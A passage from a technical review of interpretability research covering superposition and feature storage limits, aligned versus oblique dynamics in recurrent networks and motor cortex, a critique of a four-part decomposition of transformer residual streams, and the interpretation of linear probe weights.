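| 200 | 0.22 | about 12,000 |

The threshold is essential even in the first row. Without it, the squared errors over a million readings would add up to about 4,900, compared with about 20 for the squared readings of the 20 active features. A later layer that summed many raw readings would receive mostly noise. A neuron with a suitable offset sets the small errors to zero before the later layer sums them.

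Trained features needn't point in random directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that ordered circles, like the one language models form from the months, can arise when a network compresses and rebuilds features that each have a single direction. Random directions are best treated as a baseline. Training may improve on them by separating features that often occur together, or it may systematically place related features close to each other.

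### When the errors line up

The table describes typical inputs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions are needed to keep every reading within an error $\epsilon$ for every input with at most $k$ active features. On the worst input, the interfering cosines all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$. Keeping each cosine below $\epsilon/k$ keeps this sum below $\epsilon$, and random directions achieve this when the number of dimensions $d$ is about $4k^2 \ln m / \epsilon^2$, where $m$ is the number of stored features. For a million features, 20 active at once and an error of 0.5, this is about 88,000 dimensions, over twenty times the 4,096 that almost always suffice for typical inputs.

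A cleverer arrangement of directions can't reduce this by much. Garg and colleagues collect the dot products between reading and storage directions in an $m \times m$ matrix of rank at most $d$, with values near 1 on the diagonal. A low-rank matrix with such a diagonal can't be close to zero everywhere else, so when $d$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\epsilon/k$. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature has at least $2k$ such partners. At least $k$ of them shift its reading with the same sign, so an input that activates those $k$ shifts the reading by more than $\epsilon$. The number of dimensions must therefore grow at least as fast as $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$.

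If the decoder can be any nonlinear algorithm, the number of dimensions only has to grow in proportion to $k\log(m/k)$, which is fewer than a linear readout needs. Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and an activation function after the linear readout barely changes the bound. Thresholds are still useful on typical inputs because they remove small errors, but they can't remove an error large enough to cross the threshold.

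They also show that the direction that stores a feature can be almost orthogonal to the direction that reads it. Take a set of nearly orthogonal unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m, a^*, b^*$. Store feature $i$ along $c_i + 3a^*$ and read it with $c_i + 3b^*$. The dot product of these two vectors is about 1, as intended, and the dot product of the storage vector with any other feature's reading vector is about 0. Yet the cosine between the storage and reading vectors is only about 0.1, because both have length about $\sqrt{10}$. If both had to have length one, a dot product near 1 would force them to point in nearly the same direction. We therefore can't rule out a strong effect from a low cosine without also knowing the vectors' lengths.

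### Computing with superposed features

Storing features is only useful if later layers can compute with them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that must compute the logical AND of every pair of $m$ features. A single neuron can do this for one pair by adding the two features, subtracting 1 and outputting the result if it is positive. With one neuron per pair, $m = 1{,}000$ features require 499,500 neurons.

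Their construction needs far fewer neurons. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and again subtracts 1, so a neuron responds when at least two features in its subset are active. We read "A and B" by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each connection exists with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons are connected to both A and B. If A, B and a third feature are active, nearly all of these neurons output 1 and about ten output 2, so their average output is 1.1. If A and two other features are active but B is not, only the neurons that also connect to one of the other two respond, and the average is about 0.2. If three features other than A and B are active, the average is about 0.03. A threshold of 0.6 on the average therefore detects when A and B are both active, even though no single neuron represents "A and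 B". The layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron.

If the features arrive in superposition, each neuron's input weights are the sum of the reading vectors for the features in its subset. Hänni and colleagues prove that a width proportional to $\sqrt{m}$ is then enough, up to factors of $\log m$. Interference would compound over many layers, so they insert layers that shrink it before the next computation. A deep network built this way, with a width of about $m^{2/3}$, can simulate a logical circuit with $m$ features per layer, again up to logarithmic factors, provided few features are active at each step.

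The logarithmic factors are too large for these formulas to describe realistic sizes. The proof for unsuperposed inputs uses a width proportional to $\log^8 m$. For $m = 1{,}000$, that factor alone is about five million, ten times the number of pairs. The proofs show how the required width grows for very large $m$, and they cover only features that are either on or off.

Untrained layers can do something similar. Hänni and colleagues draw all the input weights from a normal distribution and use no offset. To read "A and B", they add the outputs of neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtract the outputs of the rest. If only A is active, both groups average 0.40 standard deviations of the weights, so the difference averages zero. If both are active, the same-sign group averages 0.80 and the other group 0.33. With enough neurons, the noise averages out and the difference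 shows whether A and B are both active. A linear readout can therefore find many ANDs in a layer that wasn't trained to compute them, whether or not later layers use them.

### Limits on what a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. If a network design can compute any list of $m'$ ANDs, given the right weights, those weights must hold at least on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits, because specifying a list takes that many. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights. If each holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. For $n = 4{,}096$ that is about two million, up to an unknown constant. By contrast, the number of features that $n$ dimensions can store grows exponentially with $n$.

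Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches this limit, with on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. For inputs that affect few outputs, the construction routes each input to shared groups of neurons set aside for particular outputs. They report that later work found the same technique in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

The layer that computes every AND is consistent with their limit, even though it produces about $m^2/2$ ANDs with far fewer than $m$ neurons. "Every pair" is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to encode a choice of pairs. The task also leaves out the reading vectors that would pick out particular ANDs for the next layer. Similarly, the limit is weaker for features that follow a regular pattern, because a regular list takes fewer bits to specify.

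*Compressed Computation* (2025) distinguishes two difficulties that these constructions combine: working with inputs already in superposition, and having fewer neurons than operations to perform. It studies the second by using inputs and outputs that each have their own coordinate. The circuits it describes are dense, whereas Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs. Trained networks may therefore reach the same kind of efficiency with quite different wiring.

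### Readable by a later layer

In all these constructions, a vector in the next layer reads each feature. An intermediate feature such as "A and B" needs a large dot product with the input weights of the neurons that use it. It doesn't need to align with the unembedding unless it is also direct evidence for a token. A large dot product with any other token's unembedding row would be interference. Garg and colleagues' condition that a feature's storage direction should be nearly orthogonal to other features' reading directions also applies to the output. This fits Oskin's finding that scoring a write in a later component's terms predicts its influence on that component, but scoring it through the unembedding does not.

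The next layer needs more than linear separability. Hänni and colleagues call a feature weakly linearly represented if readings along some direction are always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent. The gap can be tiny compared with the spread within each group, and then the AND of two such features may not be linearly separable even after another layer of neurons. Their constructions require a stricter property, that each reading is within a small error of 0 or 1. Features with this property can be inputs to further logic, regardless of how closely their directions align with the output.

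### The signal-to-noise argument

If most activity serves later layers and later tokens, it could disturb the prediction of the next token. Guda argues that this pressure shapes the whole state. The signal is the chosen token's lead over its closest competitors, and the noise is any variation in the state that narrows that lead. Normalisation keeps the length of the state nearly constant, so in Guda's account a network can't protect the lead by making the signal longer or the background shorter. It can only change their orientation, and it can carry large background variation as long as it points away from the rows that decide the next token.

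The premise about length has some support. In seven models, the length of the state varied between prompts by only about 2% to 4% of its average. Guda compares this with random high-dimensional vectors, which all have nearly the same length. But Guda also notes that a few very large coordinates in language models hardly change between inputs and account for a disproportionate share of the length. These coordinates alone could keep the length nearly constant, so the small variation is weak evidence that the rest of the state behaves like a random vector.

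Even if the total length is fixed, the conclusion about orientation doesn't follow as stated. A state of (3, 4) can become (4, 3), which increases the first coordinate and decreases the second without changing the length. A network can therefore strengthen the signal relative to the background within a fixed length. It can also cancel a feature it no longer needs by adding its opposite before the final layer.

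A linear readout can pick out the correct token even when the background activity is randomly oriented. For $d = 4{,}096$, RMSNorm produces a final state of length $\sqrt{d} = 64$ before applying its gains. If every unembedding row has length one and the state has a cosine of 0.1 with the correct row, that token's logit is 6.4. A randomly oriented background gives the other logits a standard deviation of only about 1, so the largest of 128,000 of them would be about 4.5. Turning the background away from the output would widen the correct token's lead, so the pressure that Guda describes may exist, but a readable prediction doesn't depend on it.

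The measured angles are also inconclusive. Averaged over layers and over ten instruction-tuned models, the angle between the row of the predicted token and the main directions of variance was 83.8° on short-answer prompts, 86.7° on open-ended prompts and 85.8° on a mixed set. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1° away from perpendicular to any single axis. Its angle with the space spanned by 12 axes is about 87°, and with 40 axes about 84°. The measured alignment with the output is therefore about what chance would produce, or somewhat stronger, unless the comparison involves dozens of axes. In the last layer, the angle on short-answer prompts fell to about 73°, a cosine of 0.29, which is clear alignment with the output.

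Guda calls this a heuristic and a constraint argument, and acknowledges that it doesn't derive how many dimensions the output-aligned part should have. Guda also didn't repeat the analysis with another token's row or a random direction in place of the predicted token's row, which would show whether the structure depends on the prediction or would appear around any reference direction. For now, the argument is a good explanation of why weakly aligned background activity does little harm, but much weaker evidence that training pushes this activity away from the output.

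### Do linear interfaces force linear features?

Attention heads move information between positions through a linear map, and the unembedding is also linear. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) make the stronger claim that any feature passing through such a linear interface must therefore occupy the same linear subspace in every context.

Their theorem assumes most of its conclusion. It applies to "communicable" features, and the definition of that term requires that a fixed weighted sum of the interface's outputs gives the feature's value in every context. That sum is the dot product of the state with a fixed direction $w$, so it follows immediately from the definition that two contexts with the same value have the same dot product with $w$. The theorem doesn't show that the features a network uses must be communicable.

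This definition of "readable through the unembedding" also doesn't require a feature to align with the output. The unembedding rows normally span the whole space, so some weighted sum of logits can read out any direction. Even a feature in the effective null space would qualify, though the weights would be very large. In practice, the definition is therefore equivalent to "linearly readable from the state".

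Saurez and colleagues also conclude that a token's own state gives the direction of its feature, so that the state for "France" points the same way as the France component of "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Linear readability doesn't imply this. Suppose the first coordinate represents France and the two phrases have states (1, 5) and (1, −5). A readout of the first coordinate gives 1 for both, although the cosine between the states is −0.92.

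The idea does better as an empirical regularity. In Llama 3 8B, the team compared the state for a class name with the average state for sentences that describe the class without naming it. On four data sets, the match was closer for the right class than for the others in 86% to 98% of attention heads. A classifier that used only the class names reached 83% on five countries and 52% on six emotions. Both scores are from the best single head, so some of the success comes from selecting the best of many heads.

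In their most informative experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the linear readout. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on its final states reached about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded as well. The form of the final state therefore depends partly on the readout. Even 20% is well above the 1% expected from guessing, so the states kept some linear structure although the readout didn't require it.

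Wider evidence supports a weaker position than theirs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that some features in a transformer almost certainly lack a single, universal, cleanly separated direction, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that researchers define the hypothesis inconsistently and often combine results from different layers and kinds of feature. It recommends that each claim name the model, the location in the network, the feature and the data.

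Where the network uses a feature matters most for weakly aligned directions. A feature that an attention head copies to another position passes through a linear map, while one that a feed-forward block uses goes through a nonlinearity right after the first weighted sum, much like the states in the modular division experiment. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge a similar exception for features that determine where a head attends. Intermediate features can therefore take forms that no single direction captures, and those that do have a direction need not share it with the output.

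## Separating large activity from activity that drives the output

Analysts often summarise a large hidden state by keeping its leading principal components, the directions along which activity varies most. The calculation uses only the activity, not the readout, so these components may have little to do with the output. In the toy exclusive-or network, the two largest components accounted for 99% of the variance but contributed nothing to the output. The same can happen in trained recurrent networks, depending largely on the size of their readout weights.

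### Why the size of the readout weights matters

A recurrent network's state $x(t)$ feeds back into itself over time, and readout weights $w$ turn it into the output $z(t)$. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, start from the identity

$$z(t) = \rho(t)\,\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert x(t) \rVert,$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the readout weights and the state. The task fixes $z$. The length of the state can't be very small, because a network with weak activity isn't stable against noise. If the readout weights are longer, $\rho$ therefore has to be smaller.

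Suppose the output must reach 1 and the state has length 10. If the readout weights have length 0.1, $\rho$ must be 1, so all the activity has to lie along the readout. If they have length 10, $\rho$ must be 0.01. A network with small weights therefore has to generate its output with its largest activity, which is called the *aligned* regime. In the *oblique* regime, the weights are large and large activity along the readout would overshoot the target, so most of the activity has to point in other directions.

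The argument depends on recurrence. A feedforward network with large readout weights can learn a task while its internal activity barely changes, which researchers call lazy learning. Schuessler and colleagues show that recurrent networks can also reach lazy solutions, but these are unstable. Training with noise slowly replaces the lazy solution with an oblique one. Without noise, the network may keep an unstable solution that is neither lazy nor oblique.

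In one study, networks were trained on five tasks from neuroscience, with all the weights free to change. Networks that started with small readout weights ended up aligned, and those that started with large ones ended up oblique. The small weights grew during training but stayed smaller than the large ones. Standard software starts networks with large readout weights by default, so a neuroscientist who trains a network as a model of the brain may get oblique dynamics without choosing them. Some of the differences between aligned and oblique networks were weaker when the recurrent weights also started small.

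### Two solutions to one task

The clearest case is a cycling task, in which the network's two outputs must trace a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a brief pulse at the start. Schuessler and colleagues trained one network with small readout weights and one with large weights. They then measured how well the leading principal components of each network's activity could reconstruct the output, using $R^2$, the share of the output's variance that a reconstruction explains.

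| | Small readout weights | Large readout weights |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ from the two largest components | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Components needed for an $R^2$ above 0.9 | at most 2 | 8 |
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 4 | 5 |

The two networks look almost the same in the last row. An analyst who kept 90% of the variance, as is common, would keep five components of the oblique network and still couldn't reconstruct its output well.

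The leading components of the oblique network are also misleading. The network's outputs trace circles in opposite directions in the two conditions, but its leading components rotate in the same direction in both. Only components with little variance contain the opposing rotations.

These large rotations have a function. The team shifted the network's state once, either along the readout or along the two largest components, and let the network keep running. In the aligned network, both shifts had lasting effects of similar size. In the oblique network, the shift along the readout made the output jump immediately but had little lasting effect, whereas the shift along the large components changed the timing of every later cycle. The components with the most variance therefore contained the activity that sustains the rhythm, but not the activity that turns it into an output.

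A network can learn to keep variance low along its readout. Large readout weights amplify any noise in their direction, and Schuessler and colleagues found that oblique networks develop a negative feedback loop that suppresses this noise. Activity in these networks fluctuated less along the readout than along random directions, whereas in aligned networks it fluctuated more.

Oblique networks also differed more from one another than aligned ones did. The gap was largest on the cycling task and smallest on a flip-flop task. On cycling, aligned networks trained from different random starts had nearly the same dynamics apart from a rotation, while the dynamics of oblique networks visibly differed. The output constrains little of an oblique network's large activity, so differences that arise during training can persist. A description of the leading components in one oblique network may therefore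 not apply to another that performs the same task.

### Motor cortex

The cycling task is modelled on an experiment by Russo and colleagues (2018), who recorded from the motor cortex and arm muscles of monkeys cycling with their arms. Muscle activity rotated in opposite ways for the two directions of cycling, but the leading components of cortical activity rotated the same way for both, as in the oblique network.

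*Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* summarises a possible reason why large activity might not drive the output. Russo and colleagues found that cortical activity, unlike muscle activity, avoids *tangling*, in which two similar states lead to very different futures. When a pen draws a figure of eight, it passes through the same point twice in different directions, so its position there doesn't determine where it goes next. A network that generates the movement from its own state needs additional activity that differs between the two crossings. That activity can be large, and it needn't affect the output at the moment of crossing.

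However, low tangling doesn't prove that the cortex generates the movement. *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program* (Kirk, Cai and Sauerbrei, 2025) notes that cortical activity is also smooth and untangled when mice walk on a flat surface, even though the spinal cord generates that rhythm and mice can still walk after damage to the motor cortex.

Kirk and colleagues recorded from mice that stepped over obstacles on a treadmill. The largest component accounted for 38% of the variance and rose as an obstacle approached, whichever forelimb went over first, so it was not a command to one limb. Two rhythmic signals accounted for another 13%, and a signal with the properties of a command for the step accounted for 1%. They report that in monkey cycling, the signals from which motor output is decoded account for about 3%.

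The 1% is small compared with the largest component's share of the variance, but it is more than the 0.4% that a random direction would hold on average, given that sessions averaged about 250 neurons. The 1% also depends partly on how the team defined a command, because they searched for a signal that met that definition.

Schuessler and colleagues compared several sets of recordings using $\rho$ and the ratio of the number of components needed to reconstruct the output to the number needed to capture 90% of the variance. In the simulated cycling networks, that ratio was 8/5, or 1.6, in the oblique regime and at most 2/4, or 0.5, in the aligned regime.

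| Recording | Readout weights | $\rho$ | Ratio of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm cycling, averaged over trials | fitted to hand velocity | 0.04–0.07 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Reaching and maze tasks, single trials | fitted to hand or finger velocity | 0.13 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Brain-computer interface, single trials | set by the experimenters | 0.17–0.23 | 0.03–0.06 in the two largest sets |

In the third row, the animals moved a cursor through a readout that the experimenters had usually placed within the largest components, so these recordings were likely to come out aligned. The cycling data were the most oblique, but their ratio was only half that of the simulated oblique network. The team reports an ordering of data sets rather than two sharply different regimes.

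The ordering may also depend partly on how the weights were obtained. Ordinary regression divides a component's covariance with the output by the component's variance. If two components correlate equally well with hand velocity and one has a hundredth of the other's variance, it gets ten times the weight. Fitted readouts therefore favour low-variance directions, whatever the real connections from cortex to muscle look like, while weights set by an experimenter don't have this bias.

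The values of $\rho$ need a chance level too. For several outputs and many time points, *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* gives the general form

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert W^{T}X \rVert_F}{\lVert W \rVert_F\,\lVert X \rVert_F},$$

where $W$ holds the readout weights, $X$ holds the activity, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For random weights, the earlier rule of one over the square root of the dimension gives about 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.07 for 200. The values in the table are close enough to these levels that a comparison between data sets should allow for the number of neurons in each.

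Experimenters have rotated the readout weights of a brain-computer interface away from the largest components of neural activity without changing the weights' size. Schuessler and colleagues report that the animals then took longer to learn, and that their activity partly rotated towards the new readout. Training can therefore change how closely cortical activity aligns with an output.

### Splitting a transformer's state into four parts

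This theory doesn't automatically apply to language models, because its stability argument concerns recurrence and a transformer's pass over a fixed text is feedforward. Researchers therefore have to measure directly whether a transformer's largest activity generates its output. To do this, Guda splits the residual stream into four parts, using the states at the last token of many prompts. The steps at each layer are as follows.

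1. **P.** Take the unembedding row of the token that the model finally predicts for the prompt, scale it to length one and call it $\hat u$. The P part of the state $h$ is $\hat u(\hat u \cdot h)$. The same row serves at every layer.
2. **D.** Subtract P from each prompt's state, and find the principal components of what is left across all the prompts. The D part is the projection onto the first few.
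3. **S.** Subtract D as well, find the principal components again, and project onto the next group.
4. **F.** Keep whatever remains, which is over 98% of the dimensions in every model.

The number of components in D and S depends on the *participation ratio*, a soft count of the directions that carry comparable variance. If the variances are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, it is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

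Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10. One direction with variance 100 plus a hundred directions with variance 1 gives a ratio of 3.96, even though half the variance lies in the hundred small directions. A ratio of about 4 therefore doesn't mean only four directions are active. To build the parts, Guda rounds the ratio to a whole number and keeps it between 2 and 12 for D and between 4 and 16 for S.

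Guda calls P, D and S together the "prediction interface" and describes D as closer to the prediction than S, and S as closer than F. "Closer" refers to the order in which the components come out, which is by variance. The method doesn't select D for having a small angle to the readout.

Principal components also describe only differences between prompts, because the analysis subtracts the average state before finding the axes. Any part of that average outside D and S ends up in F, so F contains much that is constant across prompts as well as many weak variations.

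### What removing one row leaves behind

If every prompt leads to the same predicted token, D, S and F are all orthogonal to that token's row. They may still align closely with the rows of competing tokens, and moving the state along one of those rows can change the prediction. Guda acknowledges not having tested whether D and S align with competing tokens' rows.

When predictions differ across prompts, D can contain the direction that decides between them. Suppose the row for "Yes" is $(1, 0)$ and the row for "No" is $(0, 1)$. Prompts that the model answers "Yes" have the state $(4, 1)$, and those it answers "No" have $(1, 4)$. Removing each prompt's own predicted direction leaves $(0, 1)$ for the first group and $(1, 0)$ for the second. The groups now differ only along $(1, -1)$, so this direction becomes the first component of D. It equals the "Yes" row minus the "No" row, so the cosine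 between them is 1.

The example also shows that a prompt's D part need not be orthogonal to its own P. For a "Yes" prompt, the projection of $(0, 1)$ onto that component is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which has a negative dot product with the "Yes" row. The steps guarantee orthogonality only among D, S and F, because all prompts share one set of D axes while P changes with the prediction. Guda nevertheless describes all four parts as strictly orthogonal. The reported reconstruction error of zero doesn't test this, because the four parts add up to the original state by definition, whether or not they are orthogonal.

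This matters for Guda's short-answer prompts, whose answers include "Yes", "No", "True", "False" and the letters of multiple-choice options. On these prompts, a large D component may align directly with the output, through the difference between two candidate answers.

### Dimensions that do not grow with width

Guda measured D in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and residual streams of 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions. On the 224 short-answer prompts (14 questions, each in 16 wordings), the participation ratio of D averaged 3.97 over the ten instruction-tuned models and ranged from 2.89 to 7.21 over the eight base models. Guda gives figures for S only in the instruction-tuned models, where it averaged 10.5. Neither D nor S correlated significantly with width in those ten models (0.27 for D and −0.28 for S).

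A sample of ten models is too small to rule out a moderate correlation, and the results are less consistent among the base models. D rose from 2.89 to 4.96 between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and from 3.64 to 5.36 between the two Gemma models, but fell slightly in Qwen. The instruction-tuned Llama models showed no change. Overall, the data support Guda's conclusion that D doesn't increase systematically as models get wider.

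They don't show that this is special to the prediction, because the participation ratio of F, between 33 and 65 in the instruction-tuned models, didn't grow with width either. Guda says that a wider model has more room everywhere but no more effective dimensions anywhere. The part of the state outside D and S expands in larger models only because the width grows, from 4,096 to 8,192, while D and S together still take up about 15 dimensions.

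The prompts have a much stronger influence. On 96 story openings, the average ratio for D rose from about 4 to 13.6 (range 5.9 to 23.4). The states for any $n$ prompts can vary along at most $n - 1$ dimensions, whatever the size of the model. The design of the short-answer set may impose a tighter limit. If each question had its own state and each of the four wording changes added a fixed shift, the states would vary along at most 17 dimensions, 13 to separate the questions and 4 for the wording. Guda also concludes that the prompts set the dimension. A value of 4 therefore describes how models respond to these 224 prompts and should not be read as the number of dimensions a model uses to make predictions.

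The procedure would also largely produce the increase from D to S to F from activity with no natural divisions. Suppose 200 components have variances that fall smoothly as $1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16$ and so on. Their participation ratio is 2.5. Removing the first two components, as the rounding rule requires, raises the ratio of the rest to 7.7, and removing the next eight raises it to 28. The ratio rises each time because the remaining variances are more even. Guda finds the same ordering with six different measures of dimension, but a smooth decline like this would produce that agreement too.

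### Which angle, and compared with what

Guda's main evidence that large activity is weakly aligned with the output is the angle between the predicted token's row and the principal axes, which averages 84° to 87°. Chance alone can produce these averages, depending on how many axes the comparison includes.

Guda calls it a "principal angle", which in linear algebra means an angle between subspaces. Here the term most naturally means the angle between the row and the space spanned by several leading axes, but Guda doesn't state how many.

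The squared cosine of the angle between a random direction in $d$ dimensions and a space spanned by $k$ axes averages $k/d$. We can therefore calculate how many axes would make each measured angle typical of a random direction.

| Prompts | Measured angle | Number of axes at which chance gives this angle ($d = 4{,}096$) |
|---|---|---|
| Short-answer | 83.8° | 48 |
| Open-ended | 86.7° | 14 |
| Mixed | 85.8° | 22 |

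If Guda used fewer axes than this, the predicted row is closer to the main directions of variance than a random direction would be. The measurement would suggest that activity avoids the row only if Guda used more. On the open-ended prompts, D has 12 axes in every instruction-tuned model. Chance angles for 12 axes run from 86.3° in the narrowest model to 87.8° in the widest, and the measured angles ran from 85.4° to 87.8°, so if Guda used these axes, the result is nearly indistinguishable from chance. On the short-answer prompts, D has about four axes. If Guda used those instead, the row's cosine with the space they span would be over three times the chance level.

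In the last layer, the angle fell to about 73° on the short-answer prompts, 82° on the open-ended prompts and 81° on the mixed ones, which is clearer evidence of a shift towards the output. Guda's formula uses the raw row, without centring it or folding in the normalisation gains, so part of the reference direction may not affect the model's probabilities.

### Clusters near the top, reversed groups at the bottom

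Guda reports two more geometric patterns. For the first, Guda treats each prompt as a point and divides the average distance to a point's eighth-nearest neighbour by the average distance between all pairs of points. A low value means the points form tight local groups. On the short-answer prompts, D scored 0.21 to 0.27 in the instruction-tuned versions of eight matched pairs of models, while F mostly scored 0.70 to 0.76. Guda interprets this as tighter folding near the prediction.

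Much of this difference comes from the number of dimensions. By a rough calculation, 224 points from a round normal distribution would score about 0.45 in 4 dimensions and 0.8 in 40, because distances between random points become more alike as dimensions are added. D scores lower than that, so its points are more clustered than random points would be. But each question appears in 16 wordings, so if D separates the questions, a prompt's eight nearest neighbours will usually be other wordings of the same question, and the score will be low even without folding.

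As a control, Guda repeated the analysis with ordinary principal components, without first removing P. This recovered on average 80% of the difference between D and F on the short-answer prompts, 71% on the open-ended ones and 46% on the mixed ones, which include code, mathematics and several languages. In every model and prompt set, the difference was larger with P removed. But Guda notes that the control also grouped the components differently, so it can't isolate the effect of using the predicted token.

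The second pattern surprised Guda. In D, prompts from the same group had more similar directions than prompts from different groups, as expected. In F, the reverse was true in 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set. Guda suggests that prompts with similar outputs but different D and S parts need different F parts to compensate, but acknowledges that the data don't settle this.

There is a simpler explanation that Guda doesn't test. Suppose D and S together capture the differences between the groups' average states. What remains of each prompt is then its deviation from its own group's average. Those deviations sum to zero within the group, so on average they must point away from one another. If they have equal lengths, their average cosine in a group of $m$ prompts is

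$$-\frac{1}{m-1},$$

while for prompts in different groups it is zero. The reversal would appear even if F contained nothing but unrelated noise.

Several details fit this explanation. The predicted cosine is −0.07 for the short-answer groups of 16, −0.14 for the open-ended groups of 8 and −0.33 for the mixed groups of 4. The average size of the reversal in the highest-variance part of F rises in the same order, from 0.15 to 0.25 to 0.44 on Guda's scale, which divides the difference in cosines by their spread. The pattern in S also fits. The open-ended set has 12 groups, whose averages differ along at most 11 dimensions. D has 12 axes there, so it could remove the group differences on its own, and S was already reversed in 7 of 10 models at the layer where Guda later intervened. On the other two sets, D has too few axes to do this, and S wasn't reversed in any model.

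This doesn't prove that the whole effect comes from the procedure. An analyst could check whether it does by calculating D and S from half the prompts in each group and measuring F on the other half. If the reversal is only a product of subtracting each group's own average, it should largely disappear in the second half.

Most of these patterns are present before instruction tuning. In all eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning made D separate the groups more sharply. F was reversed in seven of the eight base models.

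### Does the predicted token matter?

Guda didn't repeat the analysis with another reference direction, so the results don't establish that the state is organised around the prediction. Judging by Guda's angles, removing a random direction instead of the predicted row should give almost the same D and S in most layers. Both are nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance there, so removing either barely changes those axes. The choice of token could matter more in the last layer, where the angle is smaller and where Guda made the comparison with ordinary principal components.

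The reconstruction test from the cycling networks would more directly separate variance from output in a transformer. An analyst would keep the first $k$ principal components of the final state, replace the rest with their averages, apply the final normalisation and the unembedding, and find the smallest $k$ that restores the model's predictions. This test covers every token in the vocabulary and needs no choice of anchor. If restoring the predictions took many more components than capturing 90% of the variance, the model would be oblique in Schuessler and colleagues' sense. Guda doesn't report such a test, and instead disturbs D, S and F directly and records how the output changes.

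## What a linear probe does and does not show

Variance and alignment describe where a network's activity lies, but not what information it carries. Researchers usually look for the information with a linear probe. They run many inputs through the network, record the hidden state $h$ at one layer and token position, and label each input by some property, such as whether a statement is true. They then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

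$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for inputs with the property and close to 0 for the others. The network's own weights stay fixed. By Cover's formula, a probe with enough dimensions can fit any labels, so only accuracy on held-out inputs counts.

A probe can recover information that never appears in the output, because it can be fitted to any direction, not just the network's own readout directions. Suppose a state contains a signal of ±0.01 along a direction orthogonal to the unembedding rows for "Yes" and "No". The signal has no direct effect on the choice between these answers. But if little else varies along that direction, a probe with a weight of 100 along it recovers the signal as ±1.

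### Causal direction in the state but not in the answer

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a gap between the answers a probe can recover from a model's internal states and the answers the model gives. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on causal questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a probe on commonsense questions, froze it, and applied it to the last-token state of 80 prompts that contradict common sense. In every model, the probe recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own Yes/No answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Applying the unembedding directly to intermediate states gave the right answer only 50% to 58% of the time, so the information was not yet in the form of an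 answer.

The probe may have learned something simpler than causal direction. Its training pairs each question with a version that swaps cause and effect, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the resulting label partly coincides with the question's format. They therefore wrote six families of controlled prompts that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe and the model's Yes/No answers were both right on all of these prompts. Ding and Zhang conclude that the gap in accuracy between the probe and the answers survives this control, but these prompts show no such gap.

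The direction a probe finds also depends on how the questions are worded. Probes trained separately on five phrasings of the questions each scored at least 95%, but a probe trained on one phrasing averaged only 67% on the others.

The form of the question also affects what the output reveals. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A" in a multiple-choice question, and 26.3% of the time when asked plainly whether one caused the other. The model can evidently express the causal direction under some prompts. This doesn't prove that the same information was present when it answered wrongly, because changing the end of the prompt also changes the model's internal state.

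### Extraction weights and signal patterns

Even when a probe recovers a real signal, its weights may not point in that signal's direction. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain this with an example of two recording channels in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The first channel picks up a signal $s$ plus noise $n$, such as a heartbeat, and the second only the same noise, so the state is $(s + n,\; n)$.

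Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives $s$ exactly, so the best probe is $w = (1, -1)$. But when $s$ increases by 1, the state moves by $(1, 0)$. Haufe and colleagues call $w$ the *extraction filter* and $a = (1, 0)$ the *activation pattern*. The second coordinate contains no signal and has a large weight only because subtracting it cancels the noise.

A probe's cosine with the readout can therefore mislead in both directions. The table compares two possible readouts of this state.

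| Readout | Cosine with probe | Cosine with pattern | Change in output when $s$ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

An analyst who calculated only the probe's cosine would conclude, wrongly on both counts, that the signal drives the first output and has no direct effect on the second. The probe and the pattern can also be much less aligned than this. If the second coordinate contained only $0.1n$, the best probe would be $(1, -10)$, whose cosine with the pattern is about 0.1.

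Haufe and colleagues prove that a filter has exactly one corresponding pattern. For a single probe it is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot h)},$$

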